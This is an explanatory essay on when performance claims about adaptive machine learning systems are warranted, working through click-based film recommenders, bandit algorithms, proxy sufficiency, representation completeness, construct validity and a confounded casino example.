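# When performance claims about adaptive machine learning systems are warranted: complete representations and sufficient proxies

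## What a performance claim about an adaptive system says

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Many such programs stop changing once they are released, but an adaptive system's behaviour keeps changing, continuously or in successive versions, in response to data from its own use. Examples include film and news recommenders, chatbots that developers tune on users' ratings, and clinical risk models that hospitals retrain on new patients.

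People who build adaptive machine learning systems often claim that the systems perform well, or better than they did last year. In *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022) point out that such claims assume, without stating it, that the system's description of the world is complete enough and that the quantity it optimises is a good enough substitute for what people want. A film recommender that learns from clicks shows where this assumption enters.

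### A recommender that learns from clicks

A streaming service has thousands of films and room for a few dozen on its home page, and software chooses which ones each visitor sees. The software uses descriptions of films and visitors, which may include a film's category, year and cast, and a visitor's past clicks and the hour of the visit. Each entry in these descriptions is a feature, and the features and categories together make up the system's representation. If a visitor cares about something the representation omits, such as whether a film ends happily, that property can influence the recommendations only through features that correlate with it.

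Training starts from records of past visits: which film appeared, who saw it, whether a click followed. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, here a formula that turns features into a predicted chance of a click, until the predictions fit the records. A model can fit old records well by memorising their accidents, so engineers keep some records aside and score the finished model on these held-out data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the score as an average penalty:

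R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n the number of held-out cases, xᵢ the features of case i, yᵢ its outcome, and ℓ the penalty for predicting f(xᵢ) when yᵢ occurred. Engineers want to know the expected error R(f), the average penalty over all the cases the same source could produce. The score is a fair estimate of R(f) if the model is independent of the held-out cases, if those cases are independent draws from one unchanging source, and if there are enough of them.

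The number of records needed to evaluate a model depends on how rare its large errors are. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) repeatedly drew samples of 2,000 from California's 20,640 census block groups and trained a linear model and a decision tree on each sample to predict house prices. They scored both by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each record after training it on all the others. Averaged over 50,000 runs, the scores were almost exactly right. But the linear model scored better in about 75% of the runs, even though its actual typical error was nearly three times that of the decision tree. It made very large errors on a few unusual block groups, which were usually missing from the samples.

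So far the recommender predicts clicks, but the service and its subscribers ultimately care about something else. Suppose the target outcome is satisfaction, which the logs don't record. The service then uses the click as a proxy, a measured quantity that replaces the target outcome in training, evaluation or both. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest reward as 1 if the member clicks a recommendation and 0 otherwise. The paper describes this as a strong baseline for many applications, but notes that optimising it too hard can promote clickbait. Richer proxies use whether the member finished the film or gave it a thumbs-up.

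### Exploration and exploitation

A recommender's own choices determine which data it receives. If it never shows documentaries, it collects no evidence about them. The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces research on it to a 1933 paper by Thompson. In each round, a learning program picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs, receives a payoff from that option alone, and updates its estimate. Its goal is the largest total payoff over all rounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) compares the program to a doctor who sees how patients respond to the treatments they got but never how they would have responded to the others. In each round, the program must therefore choose whether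 to exploit, which means taking the option that looks best now, or explore, which means trying another option to learn about it.

Pure exploitation can get stuck on the worse option. Suppose visitors click on 10% of the thrillers they see and 15% of the documentaries, and the recommender begins by showing ten of each. There is about a one-in-five chance that none of the ten documentaries gets a click. If that happens and at least one thriller is clicked, a greedy rule, which always shows the category with the higher estimated click rate, will show only thrillers from then on. The estimate for documentaries stays at zero because no new data arrive to correct it.

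The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule, which chooses at random with a small probability ε and otherwise chooses greedily. With ε at 10% and two categories, the one that looks worse still gets 5% of showings, or 50 in every thousand, so the documentaries' true rate becomes apparent. Once documentaries lead, thrillers still get 5% of showings, which reduces clicks by about 2.5 per thousand showings. A more selective method, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, gives each option's estimate a bonus that shrinks as that option is tried more often, and picks the option with the highest total.

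In a contextual bandit, the program also receives some features of the situation before it chooses. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats news recommendation this way, with clicks as the payoff, and reports 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that did not use context.

### Continuous learning and periodic retraining

*Recital 12* of the EU AI Act explains adaptiveness as self-learning capabilities that let a system change while in use. A bandit that updates after every click fits that wording exactly. Other systems change at intervals. AI Council's talk *A Multi-Armed Bandit Framework for Recommendations at Netflix* describes frequent updates from feedback that the company collects over a past window, and a hospital might retrain its risk model once a year.

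Periodic retraining produces a series of fixed versions, and engineers can test each one before release. A system that learns after every interaction keeps changing, so a performance claim about it is about either a snapshot of the system or its update rule.

A system that updates faster also tends to have poorer evidence about outcomes. A member may take weeks to finish a series, as Pan and colleagues point out, and a recommender that waits for that information handles newer titles badly. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off between a delayed reward and quick proxies that reflect the long-term goal imperfectly.

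### The parts of the claim

"Clicks rose 5%" leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it. A performance claim has six parts, which the film service might fill in as follows.

| Part | What it settles | In the film example |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Which model, settings and update rule | The release of 1 March, without further updates |
| Population | Whose visits, and which films | Adult subscribers in Canada, full catalogue |
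| Period | When the result holds | 1 to 28 March |
| Measure | What the service counts, and how it summarises the counts | Clicks per hundred films shown |
| Target outcome | What the claim is ultimately about | Viewers' satisfaction with what they watched |
| Comparison | Better than what | The previous release, on a random half of visits in the same weeks |

A percentage change should be reported with the measure it refers to. A rise from 10 clicks per hundred to 10.5 is a 5% rise, but some readers will take "5%" to mean a rise from 10 to 15 clicks per hundred.

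Binette and Reiter borrow a similar requirement from clinical trials, where researchers must define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. They also require evaluators to state how they handle awkward data. For the recommender, that would include visits by automated programs and pages the visitor closed before the films appeared.

Which of two systems performs better can depend on the population they are evaluated on. Binette and Reiter give success rates for two older language models on a test of following formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama therefore has the higher overall success rate only if easy questions make up more than about 53% of the total. A claim that either model is "better at following formats" must specify the mix of easy and hard questions.

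### From "clicks rose 5%" to "users are better served"

The first statement reports a count, and the second is about people. Getting from one to the other takes several inferences, each with its own assumption. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 22 machine learning practitioners, suggests treating such assumptions as premises of an argument. If a premise is false, the conclusion loses support, though it may still be true.

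Inferring the outcome from the proxy assumes that a version with more clicks also leaves viewers more satisfied. A sufficient proxy would justify this assumption, because once its value is known, knowing which version produced it adds no information about satisfaction. Clicks would not be a sufficient proxy if the new version's extra clicks came from misleading thumbnails, since a click would then be weaker evidence of satisfaction under the new version than under the old.

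The service makes another inference if it concludes that its recommender now picks the right films. It assumes that the model's features form a complete representation, one that leaves out nothing that would change which film is best to show. This is a stronger claim than that the model predicts clicks well, because a model could make the best possible use of category and cast even if viewers choose films for other reasons.

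A performance claim also depends on an inference from test data to data in use. A held-out score measures performance on cases from the same source as the training records. It can be a poor guide to performance in use when there is distribution shift, a difference between those records and the data the system later receives. In practice it can be hard to tell whether this inference has failed or the one from the proxy to the actual goal. Pan and colleagues report that models with better offline scores often produced flat or even negative results in A/B tests, which compare versions live on randomly assigned users. They usually attribute this to a proxy that is poorly aligned with long-term satisfaction, but distribution shift could produce the same pattern.

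People also confuse a trained model with the procedure that produced it. "Our recommender works" may refer to the model now running or to the whole process of collecting clicks and retraining. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) distinguishes the two mathematically. A fitted model's risk is its expected penalty on new cases, and the algorithm's risk is the average risk of the models it would produce from random training sets of a given size. Held-out data can be used to estimate the model's risk. Luo and Barber prove that no black-box test, which runs the algorithm without analysing how it works, can provide much information about the algorithm's risk unless the available data are many times larger than the training set in question. A single procedure may also produce models that score similarly on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere,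 which is called underspecification.

Finally, a result for the current version has to hold for the next one. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats the time period as part of what a study describes, so a result for one version does not apply to a later version just because the product kept its name. An adaptive system is continually updated, and the training data for each new version come partly from the previous version's choices.

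Evidence that supports each step separately may not support the whole claim. Reynolds illustrates this with a hypothetical law firm. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. Both findings are sound, but neither study tested for omissions. If the tool omits a controlling case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the gap, a fifth of the final memos are defective. The film service would make the same mistake if it combined its own click figures with a survey showing that clicks tracked satisfaction on another service with different films and viewers.

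### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because intelligence and anxiety, like satisfaction, can't be measured directly. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) defines the psychologists' term, construct validity, as whether a measurement measures what people say it measures. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), they recommended checking that two independently built measures of the same thing correlate strongly. For the recommender, one could compare clicks with the ratings viewers give after watching.

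Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this tradition to benchmarks, which are standard tests that rank models by score. They treat validity as a property of an inference from a score, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another. They ask researchers to define the intended inference, specify the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

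Broader claims must meet more conditions. Internal validity consists of the three requirements on held-out data given earlier. A claim about performance beyond the original test also needs external validity, which means that results are similar on related problems and data, and that the score is informative about other reasonable metrics. Content validity requires that the prediction problem, the data and the metric represent the task named in the claim. A claim about usefulness also needs consequential validity, which requires that the metric reflect what good and bad results are worth to the people affected, and that the test match the conditions of use. For theoretical claims such as "nobody could predict this outcome any better", Freiesleben and Zezulka add auxiliary validity, a further set of conditions that includes having every relevant feature in the data.

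Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this narrowing with ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models scored about 11 to 14% worse but kept their ranking. Rankings were also fairly stable on other image collections. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often a model will err on images in general.

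Developers often skip this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), citing a review by Bean and colleagues, reports that slightly under half of the benchmarks examined had neither a rationale nor data to show that they measured what they were meant to. "Users are better served" is a claim about usefulness, so by Freiesleben and Zezulka's standard it needs internal, external, content and consequential validity. From the click counts alone, the film service can say that its March release drew more clicks from Canadian subscribers than the previous release did.

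## A recommender that fails while its metrics report success

A film service can truthfully report more clicks while its viewers find less that they like. Zobel and colleagues simulated a recommender to show how far the two can drift apart, and they use the simulations to support a general argument with three premises:

1. A computer's representation of people is never complete, because a program works only with the features and actions that someone chose to record.
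2. Incompleteness can leave a learning system no better than one that chooses at random.
3. The system cannot discover this, because it judges its results by the same incomplete record.

They conclude that performance claims tacitly assume that the representation is complete and the proxy is sufficient, and that this assumption can be false even when the system's own metrics show no sign of failure.

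Zobel and colleagues distinguish this problem from bias, which they attribute to faults such as wrong labels, missing records or badly drawn samples, none of which occur in their simulated data. They also accept that developers can fix any particular gap once they know about it, and that in machine learning without user feedback, a system with an incomplete description usually still performs better than random. Simulations can't show that every representation of people has gaps, so the models are relevant only to the other two premises.

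### The baseline

All the models have the same basic design. A server sorts films into 100 categories, labelled 0 to 99, and repeatedly offers one user a list of 20 films. It starts with no knowledge of the user and learns only from that user's clicks. The design comes from *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), which studied how recommendations change a user's interests over time. The simulated user in that paper decides independently whether to click each listed item, and becomes a little more or less interested in it after each showing. Zobel and colleagues keep the independent clicks in their baseline but hold the user's tastes fixed.

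The baseline user likes a film from any of the first 50 categories with probability 0.75, and a film from any of the other 50 with probability 0.5. This user clicks on the films they like and on no others. For each category a, the server keeps one number:

θ(a) = clicks on category a / times category a appeared

The server usually offers the 20 categories with the highest θ. Occasionally it explores by offering 20 categories at random, with a probability proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of lists so far. Exploration becomes rare but never stops, so every category keeps getting new trials and each θ(a) tends to the true probability that the user likes a film from that category.

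Zobel and colleagues score a list by adding up these true probabilities for its 20 categories. The true reward is therefore the expected number of films on the list that the user would like. The best possible list scores 20 × 0.75 = 15, and a random list would average 12.5. The server's average reaches 14.95 after 1,000 lists, so learning works here, though Zobel and colleagues note that many users would not wait that long for good recommendations. A UCB server approaches the same limit somewhat faster.

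### A user who clicks until something pleases

In the second model the server stays the same and the user changes. This user opens films in list order and stops at the first one they like. They like every film in one category and no others, but they don't know the category's name. Zobel and colleagues suggest foreign-language dark romantic miniseries as an example. The user now searches by clicking, so most clicks land on films they don't like. The server still counts each click as a liked film.

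Suppose the user likes only category 5 and the server displays films in the order of their labels. Until category 5 appears on a list, the user clicks all 20 films on every list and finds nothing, so every category shown has a θ of 1, the highest possible value. When category 5 does appear, the user clicks it and stops, so the categories after it go unclicked and their θ falls. Categories 0 to 4 come before it, so the user always clicks them and their θ stays at 1. In the long run, every list chosen by θ contains categories 0 to 5 and draws six clicks. The server therefore estimates the reward as 6, while the true reward is 1.

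If the user likes only category 90, the outcome is much worse. Ninety categories come before it in the display order, and each keeps a θ of 1 once it has appeared. Category 90 also has a θ of 1, but the server breaks ties in favour of the lower label, so categories 0 to 19 take all 20 places. Category 90 then appears only in the increasingly rare random lists. The server counts 20 clicks per list, the maximum, while the true reward tends to 0.

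More data can't correct this error. In the earlier documentary example, exploration helped because the low estimate came from too few trials. Here θ(90) is exactly right, and the errors are in the estimates for the categories shown in place of category 90. Each time category 7 is shown, for example, it gets another click, which confirms its θ of 1. Zobel and colleagues found the same long-run behaviour with a UCB server, whose bonus for rarely tried options also depends on clicks measuring liking.

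Exploration does determine how long the user waits for the first good list. If the server explores with a constant probability ε, Zobel and colleagues show that the average wait until the liked category first appears is 100/(20ε) lists, which is 50 lists if ε is 10% and 500 if it is 1%. If the server never explores, the first list has a one-in-five chance of containing the liked category. Otherwise the user clicks all 20 films, all 20 get a θ of 1, and the server offers the same categories forever.

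The click total also moves in the wrong direction. The user who likes category 5 produces 20 clicks per list before the server finds that category and about 6 afterwards, so clicks fall by 70% when the user starts getting something to watch.

Because a user with a single taste is an extreme case, Zobel and colleagues also simulate one who likes films from category 3 with probability 0.88, category 26 with 0.62, category 45 with 0.54 and category 77 with 0.92. By their analysis, the server ends up offering categories 0 to 19, which include only category 3 of these four. The user always clicks categories 0 to 3, and clicks the other 16 only in the 12% of cases where the film from category 3 disappoints. The server therefore counts an average of 4 + 0.12 × 16 = 5.92 clicks per list, while the true reward is 0.88.

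### Comparing the server with random lists

These figures show that the server's estimates are badly wrong, but not whether its recommendations are worse than random ones. A random list of 20 contains any given category with probability 0.2, so its expected true reward is 0.2 times the sum of the user's liking probabilities. For the user with four liked categories, this is 0.2 × (0.88 + 0.62 + 0.54 + 0.92) = 0.59.

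| What the user likes | Server's estimate | True reward, learning server | True reward, random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 only | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Category 90 only | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Categories 3, 26, 45 and 77 | 5.92 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The server does worse than random lists only when the user likes category 90. When the user likes category 5, the server achieves the highest possible true reward because that category is on every list, although the user has to click through five unwanted films to reach it.

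For the user with four liked categories, random lists would do worse than the learning server. Zobel and colleagues remark that random lists would do better because they would keep including categories 26, 45 and 77, but such lists would also leave out category 3 four times in five, which loses more than the other three categories add. Random lists would also do worse on how often the user finds at least one film they like, at about 48% of the time compared with 88% for the learning server. The best list, with all four categories on it, would succeed 99.8% of the time.

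Even 0.88 is probably too low for the learning server. Whenever a user likes the film from category 3, they don't click on the films from categories 4 to 19, so the θ of those categories falls well below 1. Category 26 at first appears only in random lists, usually without category 3, so it would have a higher θ and would sometimes displace one of them.

On average across users, the server with a fixed display order is still no better than random. If 100 users each like a different category, the server ends up with a true reward of 1 for the 20 users whose category has a label from 0 to 19, and 0 for the other 80. The average is 0.2, the same as for random lists. But random lists would give each user something to watch on one visit in five, while the server satisfies a fifth of the users every time and the rest almost never. The server's own estimates for the same 100 users would average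 about 18 liked films per list.

So the premise that learning can be no better than random is true of this model if we average over users or pick an unlucky one. The argument needs only one such case. How far the case applies to real recommenders depends on the conditions needed to produce it.

### The fixed display order

The result for category 90 requires the server to show films in the same order every time. Zobel and colleagues state this condition in their proof and plot captions. Their printed algorithm differs slightly because it chooses at random when more than 20 categories are tied for a place.

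The result changes if the server picks at random among tied categories but still displays the chosen films by label. Categories 0 to 90 all have a θ of 1, so 91 categories are tied for 20 places, and category 90 appears in 20/91, or 22%, of lists. The user then does slightly better than with random lists instead of getting nothing.

Shuffling the positions helps much more. In a shuffled list that contains category 90, each of the other categories has an even chance of coming after it, and the user doesn't click the ones that do. A single missed click keeps θ below 1 however many clicks follow. If the server began with 80 random lists in shuffled order, about 79% of the other categories would already have at least one missed click. Category 90 would have none, because the user clicks it whenever it appears. Eventually it would be the only category with a θ of 1 and would appear on every list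 chosen by θ.

If the server then displayed the films in order of θ, category 90 would come first, and the user would click once and stop. The true reward would rise from 0 to 1, matching the server's estimate, while the click total per list would fall from 20 to 1.

Zobel and colleagues concede that if tied films appear in random order, the liked category will eventually surface and stay, though they add that this may take longer than is realistic. Their result therefore reflects both a user who clicks until satisfied and a server that never varies the order. Many real systems do vary the order. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, point out that one can separate the effect of a link's position from that of its relevance only if the link has appeared in different positions. They say this is usually the case because a search engine's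 results vary constantly.

One could also object that a user who likes only category 5 might notice that the first five films are never any good and start with the sixth. Zobel and colleagues reply that the server would then lower its estimates for categories 0 to 4 and move category 5 up the list, so the user, still starting with the sixth film, would get unwanted films again. This reply holds for a user who chooses by position alone and is slow to change again. It also implies that the server's estimates would be correct for a while.

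### Where the clicking stops

Zobel and colleagues say that the server cannot learn that order matters to this user. This is true of the server they define, because it reduces each category's history to one average, but the log it computes the averages from contains more information. For each list, the log can record which films the user clicked and their positions. This user's clicks always form an unbroken run from the top of the list, and if the run ends before the list does, the last film clicked is the one the user liked.

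Even with the fixed display order, an analyst could identify category 90 from the log. In about 87% of the random lists that contain it, at least one category from 91 to 99 comes later, and the user leaves it unclicked. Whenever the clicks stop before the end of a list, the last click is therefore on category 90. An analyst who tabulated these last clicks would find the liked category from the first such list, while dozens of categories were still tied in θ.

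Search engine researchers had described this user more than a decade earlier. Chapelle and Zhang assume that people read search results from the top down. They separate the probability that a result attracts a click, a, from the probability that the page satisfies the person who clicked, s. A satisfied user stops. An unsatisfied one goes on to the next result with probability γ, which measures persistence. The relevance of a result is then the chance that it satisfies a user who looks at it:

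r = a × s

If γ is 1, an unsatisfied user always goes on, as in the second model, and both probabilities come from counting. Every result down to the last click counts as examined, and a is the share of a result's examinations that led to a click. The last click in each session counts as the satisfying one, so s is the share of a result's clicks that were the last in their session. For the user who likes category 5, the long-run lists give category 5 an a and an s of 1. Categories 0 to 4 also have an a of 1, but their s is 0. Multiplying a by s gives a relevance of 1 for category 5 and 0 for the five categories in front of it.

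Chapelle and Zhang tested the model on 58 million search sessions. They removed the sessions in which a link appeared at the top of the results, then predicted from the rest how often users would click it there. The predictions were best with γ at 0.9 and only slightly worse with γ at 1, so clicking until satisfied is close to what people did.

One of their examples is the query "myspace" in the UK. Users clicked the main MySpace site 97% of the time when it came first, but only 11% of the time when it came second, below the site's UK version. A model that adjusted only for position predicted a click rate of 21% in first place, and theirs predicted 95%. The adjustment for position failed because how much attention the second result gets depends on how good the first one is. The server in the second model has a cruder version of this flaw, since it treats clicks on a film as independent of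 the films above it.

The method fails in some cases, such as when a user clicks every film but leaves with nothing. It then counts the last click as satisfying and credits whichever film came last. Chapelle and Zhang had a similar problem with users who went to the next page of results. They extended their model to include links above and below the results, so that a click on "next" counted as a sign of dissatisfaction, and their rankings improved by 2.2%.

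Real users also skip items, which makes the end of a session harder to interpret. In *DCM Bandits*, Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2016) give the example of a user who clicks the second and third items in a list of four. The third item may have satisfied the user, or the user may have remained unsatisfied, looked at the fourth and found it unattractive, and the log is the same in both cases. Their bandit algorithm nevertheless learns to satisfy such users without observing satisfaction, provided it is given information about which positions are most likely to end a search. In their experiments it performed well even when the model of the user was somewhat wrong.

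These methods are still in use. *CLAX* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) describes a software library that implements ten click models, including Chapelle and Zhang's, and can train them on more than a billion search sessions in about two hours. The paper also lists a variant in which users always continue until they are satisfied.

This undermines the claim that the failure in the second model is undiscoverable, because an existing method would detect it from data that the server already receives. The field had already solved the example that Zobel and colleagues chose, but somebody first had to think of a user who clicks in that way and write a model of them. For some interfaces, nobody has done this satisfactorily. Streaming services often arrange films on their home pages in carousels, which are rows that the user scrolls sideways, with one topic per row. According to *From Click Modeling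 to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026), only one click model for carousels has been published, and its assumptions don't fully fit how people browse them.

### A liked category with no label

The second model has labels for everything the user cares about, so its failure comes from the proxy. In the third model, the user clicks on all the films they like and no others, so clicks measure liking correctly, but the representation is incomplete. The server has 100 labels such as drama, comedy and thriller, while the user likes only films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia. No label corresponds to this hidden category, but every label contains some of its films.

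The server also learns by a different rule. Each label has a score, which starts at 0.5 and rises by 1 with every click. The server fills each of the 20 places on a list by picking a label with probability proportional to its score, then picking a random film with that label.

At the start, half of the films under every label belong to the hidden category. When the user watches a film, the server replaces it with a new one, which has a 50% chance of being a film the user likes. Films the user ignores stay in stock. In the settings Zobel and colleagues use, each label holds 50 films, so every click lowers the share of liked films under that label by one percentage point on average.

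Each click therefore raises a label's score and lowers its share of liked films. After n clicks, the score is 0.5 + n and the share is 0.5 − 0.01n. A label with 30 clicks has a score of 30.5, but the user likes only 20% of its films. A label with 10 clicks has a score of 10.5, and the user likes 40% of its films. The server gives the first label nearly three times as many places as the second, so between these two labels it picks a liked film about 25% of the time. Choosing between them at random would give 30%. Zobel and colleagues compare the server to a predator that eats its prey fastest wherever it has eaten best so far.

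The learning server is therefore worse than random lists in this model, and the simulations confirm it. But the damage is limited, because both systems eventually collect every available click. Each label can yield 50 clicks before its liked films run out, for a total of 5,000. Random lists collect half of these clicks in about 350 visits, and the learning server takes longer.

The server's own log also shows the failure, since each click marks a film the user liked and clicks per list fall from about 10 towards zero. The scoring rule is partly at fault too, because it counts a label's clicks without dividing them by the number of times the label was shown. A server that tracked each label's recent click rate could detect which labels were running out.

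Zobel and colleagues then remove the depletion. The user now gives each film a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the server replaces all 20 films after every list, whether or not the user liked them. They prove that with random lists, the share of liked films under each label settles around its starting value of 50%. The learning server's shares tend towards the same value, though more slowly for labels it rarely shows. Both systems offer about 10 liked films per list. In the simulations, the learning server sometimes does better than random lists but usually does slightly worse, and a UCB server does about as well as random lists.

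This version supports the premise about randomness most directly, and its failure is hard to see. The user likes half of the films, the figure is stable, and no one could tell from it that a better description of the films could have doubled it. Comparison with a group of users who received random lists would show that the learning had added nothing.

### When the labels carry some information

The third model gives every label the same share of liked films at the start. This assumption decides the outcome, because if the user likes 50% of dramas and 50% of thrillers, a film's label doesn't help predict whether the user will like it. With such labels, a learning method could beat random choice only by tracking which labels it had depleted.

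Real labels are usually more informative. Spanish, Mexican and Colombian films probably make up more of some categories than others. Suppose that 20 of the 100 labels contain 90% liked films and the other 80 contain 40%. The overall share is still 50%, so random lists still offer 10 liked films out of 20. The server uses the same scoring rule and replaces every film it shows so that the shares stay constant.

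The server does not favor any label when it makes the first list, so on average 4 of the 20 films come from the richer labels and 16 from the poorer ones. The user clicks 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 films from the richer labels and 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 from the poorer ones. This raises the richer labels' combined score from 10 to 13.6 and the poorer labels' from 40 to 46.4. The richer labels' share of the total rises from 20% to 22.7%, and the next list contains about 10.3 liked films instead of 10.

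The advantage compounds because labels with more places get more clicks, and richer labels also get more clicks per place. An approximate calculation that tracks the average scores puts the server at about 16 liked films per list after 100 lists and more than 17 after 1,000. The limit is 18, which the server would reach if it showed only films with the richer labels. A server with a label for the hidden category itself would reach 20.

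The representation in this example is as incomplete as before, since it still has no label for what the user likes. Yet in the long run the user misses only 2 liked films per list as a result, and learning gains 8 over random choice. The gain shrinks with weaker labels. If the richer labels contained 55% liked films and the others 48.75%, the overall share would again be 50%, and the server could gain at most one liked film per list. It gains nothing only when all labels have the same share of liked films, which is the case Zobel and colleagues simulated.

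## What a complete representation requires, and whether a gap can be noticed

In the last film example, the server had no label for what the user liked but still came within two films per list of the best possible result. An omission does harm only if it leads to worse choices, so a useful definition of completeness must refer to a task, meaning a set of available actions and a target outcome.

Let x stand for the recorded features of a situation, u for everything about the situation that they leave out, and m(a, x, u) for the average target outcome if the system takes action a. The representation is complete if every x has an action a* such that

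m(a*, x, u) ≥ m(a, x, u)

for every other action a and every u that can occur with x. Someone who learned u as well would still choose a*.

Suppose a service must recommend either a comedy or a documentary. Children are watching on half of visits, but the service's features don't show which ones. With children present, viewers like the comedy 90% of the time and the documentary 20%. Without them, the figures are 60% and 40%. Knowing whether children are watching would greatly improve the service's predictions, but the comedy is the better choice either way, so the representation is complete for this task.

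If viewers without children liked the documentary 70% of the time instead, the representation would be incomplete. The comedy would still do better on average, at 75% against 45%, but a service that knew who was watching could please 80% of viewers, five percentage points more than if it showed everyone the comedy.

### Sufficient statistics, Markov states and realizability

Completeness is similar to three conditions from statistics and learning theory but not equivalent to any of them. One is sufficiency. A sufficient statistic summarizes data without losing any information about an unknown quantity. Similarly, features are sufficient if, once x and the action are known, knowing u doesn't improve predictions of the outcome. Such features are complete, because u can't change which action is best if it doesn't change the predicted outcome of any action. But features can be complete without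 being sufficient, as the first comedy example shows.

When actions have later consequences, learning theory usually assumes that the system's description of the present, its state, has the Markov property: given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. A list of a member's favourite genres lacks this property if members who stopped halfway through a series last night tend to want the next episode today. Adding "series in progress" to the state may restore it. But the property only rules out omissions that the recorded past could fill. Even when it holds, a fact that was never recorded can change which action is best.

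*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) describes realizability as the assumption that some model in the learner's class gives the true value of every action exactly. A learner with complete features fails this condition if it can fit only straight lines and the outcome follows a curve. The film server with the hidden category had incomplete features but still met the condition, because it could represent each label's 50% appeal exactly.

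### Gaps and faulty data

Several ordinary faults in data can look like a gap in the representation but have different remedies. Suppose a film's language decides whether a viewer likes it. If the catalogue's language field is blank for some films, staff can fill in the missing values. If the records come mostly from weekend visitors, the sample is biased, and the service can collect more weekday visits. If there are only twenty visits, the service can wait for more. If the catalogue has no language field, the representation itself has a gap, and none of these remedies helps.

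Noise is harder to tell apart from a gap. An outcome is noisy if it varies even when every relevant factor stays the same. If a learner has no language field, outcomes also vary when every factor it records stays the same, so its records may look just like those of a viewer whose tastes are partly random.

### A casino with two equal machines

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, gives an example in which both standard bandit algorithms and a randomised trial fail because a feature is missing. An unobserved confounder is an unrecorded factor that affects both the choice someone makes and the result. In the example, the two confounders are whether a gambler is drunk and whether the slot machines' lights are blinking. A casino has learned that these predict which of two machines the gambler will play, and it installs machines that sense both and adjust the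 odds. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing.

| Gambler | Lights | Machine the gambler prefers | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

In every row, the gambler prefers the worse machine, so gamblers who choose for themselves win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20)/4 = 15% of the time.

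The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so inspectors recruit gamblers at random and send each to a random machine. These gamblers win (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time on M1 and (50 + 10 + 20 + 40)/4 = 30% on M2, so the casino passes. The inspectors' figure is correct for gamblers they assign at random, but it is twice what ordinary gamblers win.

A standard bandit algorithm estimates the same two averages as the inspectors, because it picks the machine and ignores what the gambler would have picked. In simulations by Bareinboim and his co-authors, four such algorithms, including ε-greedy and UCB, chose the better machine no more often than a coin toss would. More plays don't help, because the two averages are equal.

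The remedy is to ask gamblers which machine they were about to play and record the answer as a feature. Those about to play M1 are in the first or last row of the table, where M1 wins 15% of the time on average and M2 wins 45%. For those about to play M2, the figures are reversed. The best rule is therefore to play the other machine, which wins 45% of the time. Someone who could see both the lights and the gambler's sobriety would do no better, since the better machine in each row wins 50%, 50%, 40% and 40% of the time, which also averages 45%. So this feature makes the representation complete for the task. The predictions still don't account for sobriety, though, because a gambler who follows the rule wins 50% of the time if sober and 40% if drunk.

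Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each and measured regret, the reward a learner loses compared with always taking the best action. They used Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best given the data so far. Without access to the gamblers' inclinations, its regret averaged about 150 wins, as expected from losing 15 percentage points on each of 1,000 plays. With access to them, regret fell to about 11. It fell to about 1 in a version that also started with data on how often gamblers win when they follow their inclination, and that favoured whichever machine was ahead.

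With a second set of odds, the observational and randomised data favour different machines. Gamblers who choose for themselves win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, while those in a randomised trial win 35% on M1 and 37.5% on M2. Sending everyone to M2, the better machine in the trial, produces wins 37.5% of the time, but sending each gambler to the machine they did not prefer raises this to 45%.

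*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retells the casino example and calls the situation far from contrived. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical parallel, in which doctors prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients, whose better nutrition also affects their recovery. The doctor's first choice then provides information about the patient that may be missing from the chart.

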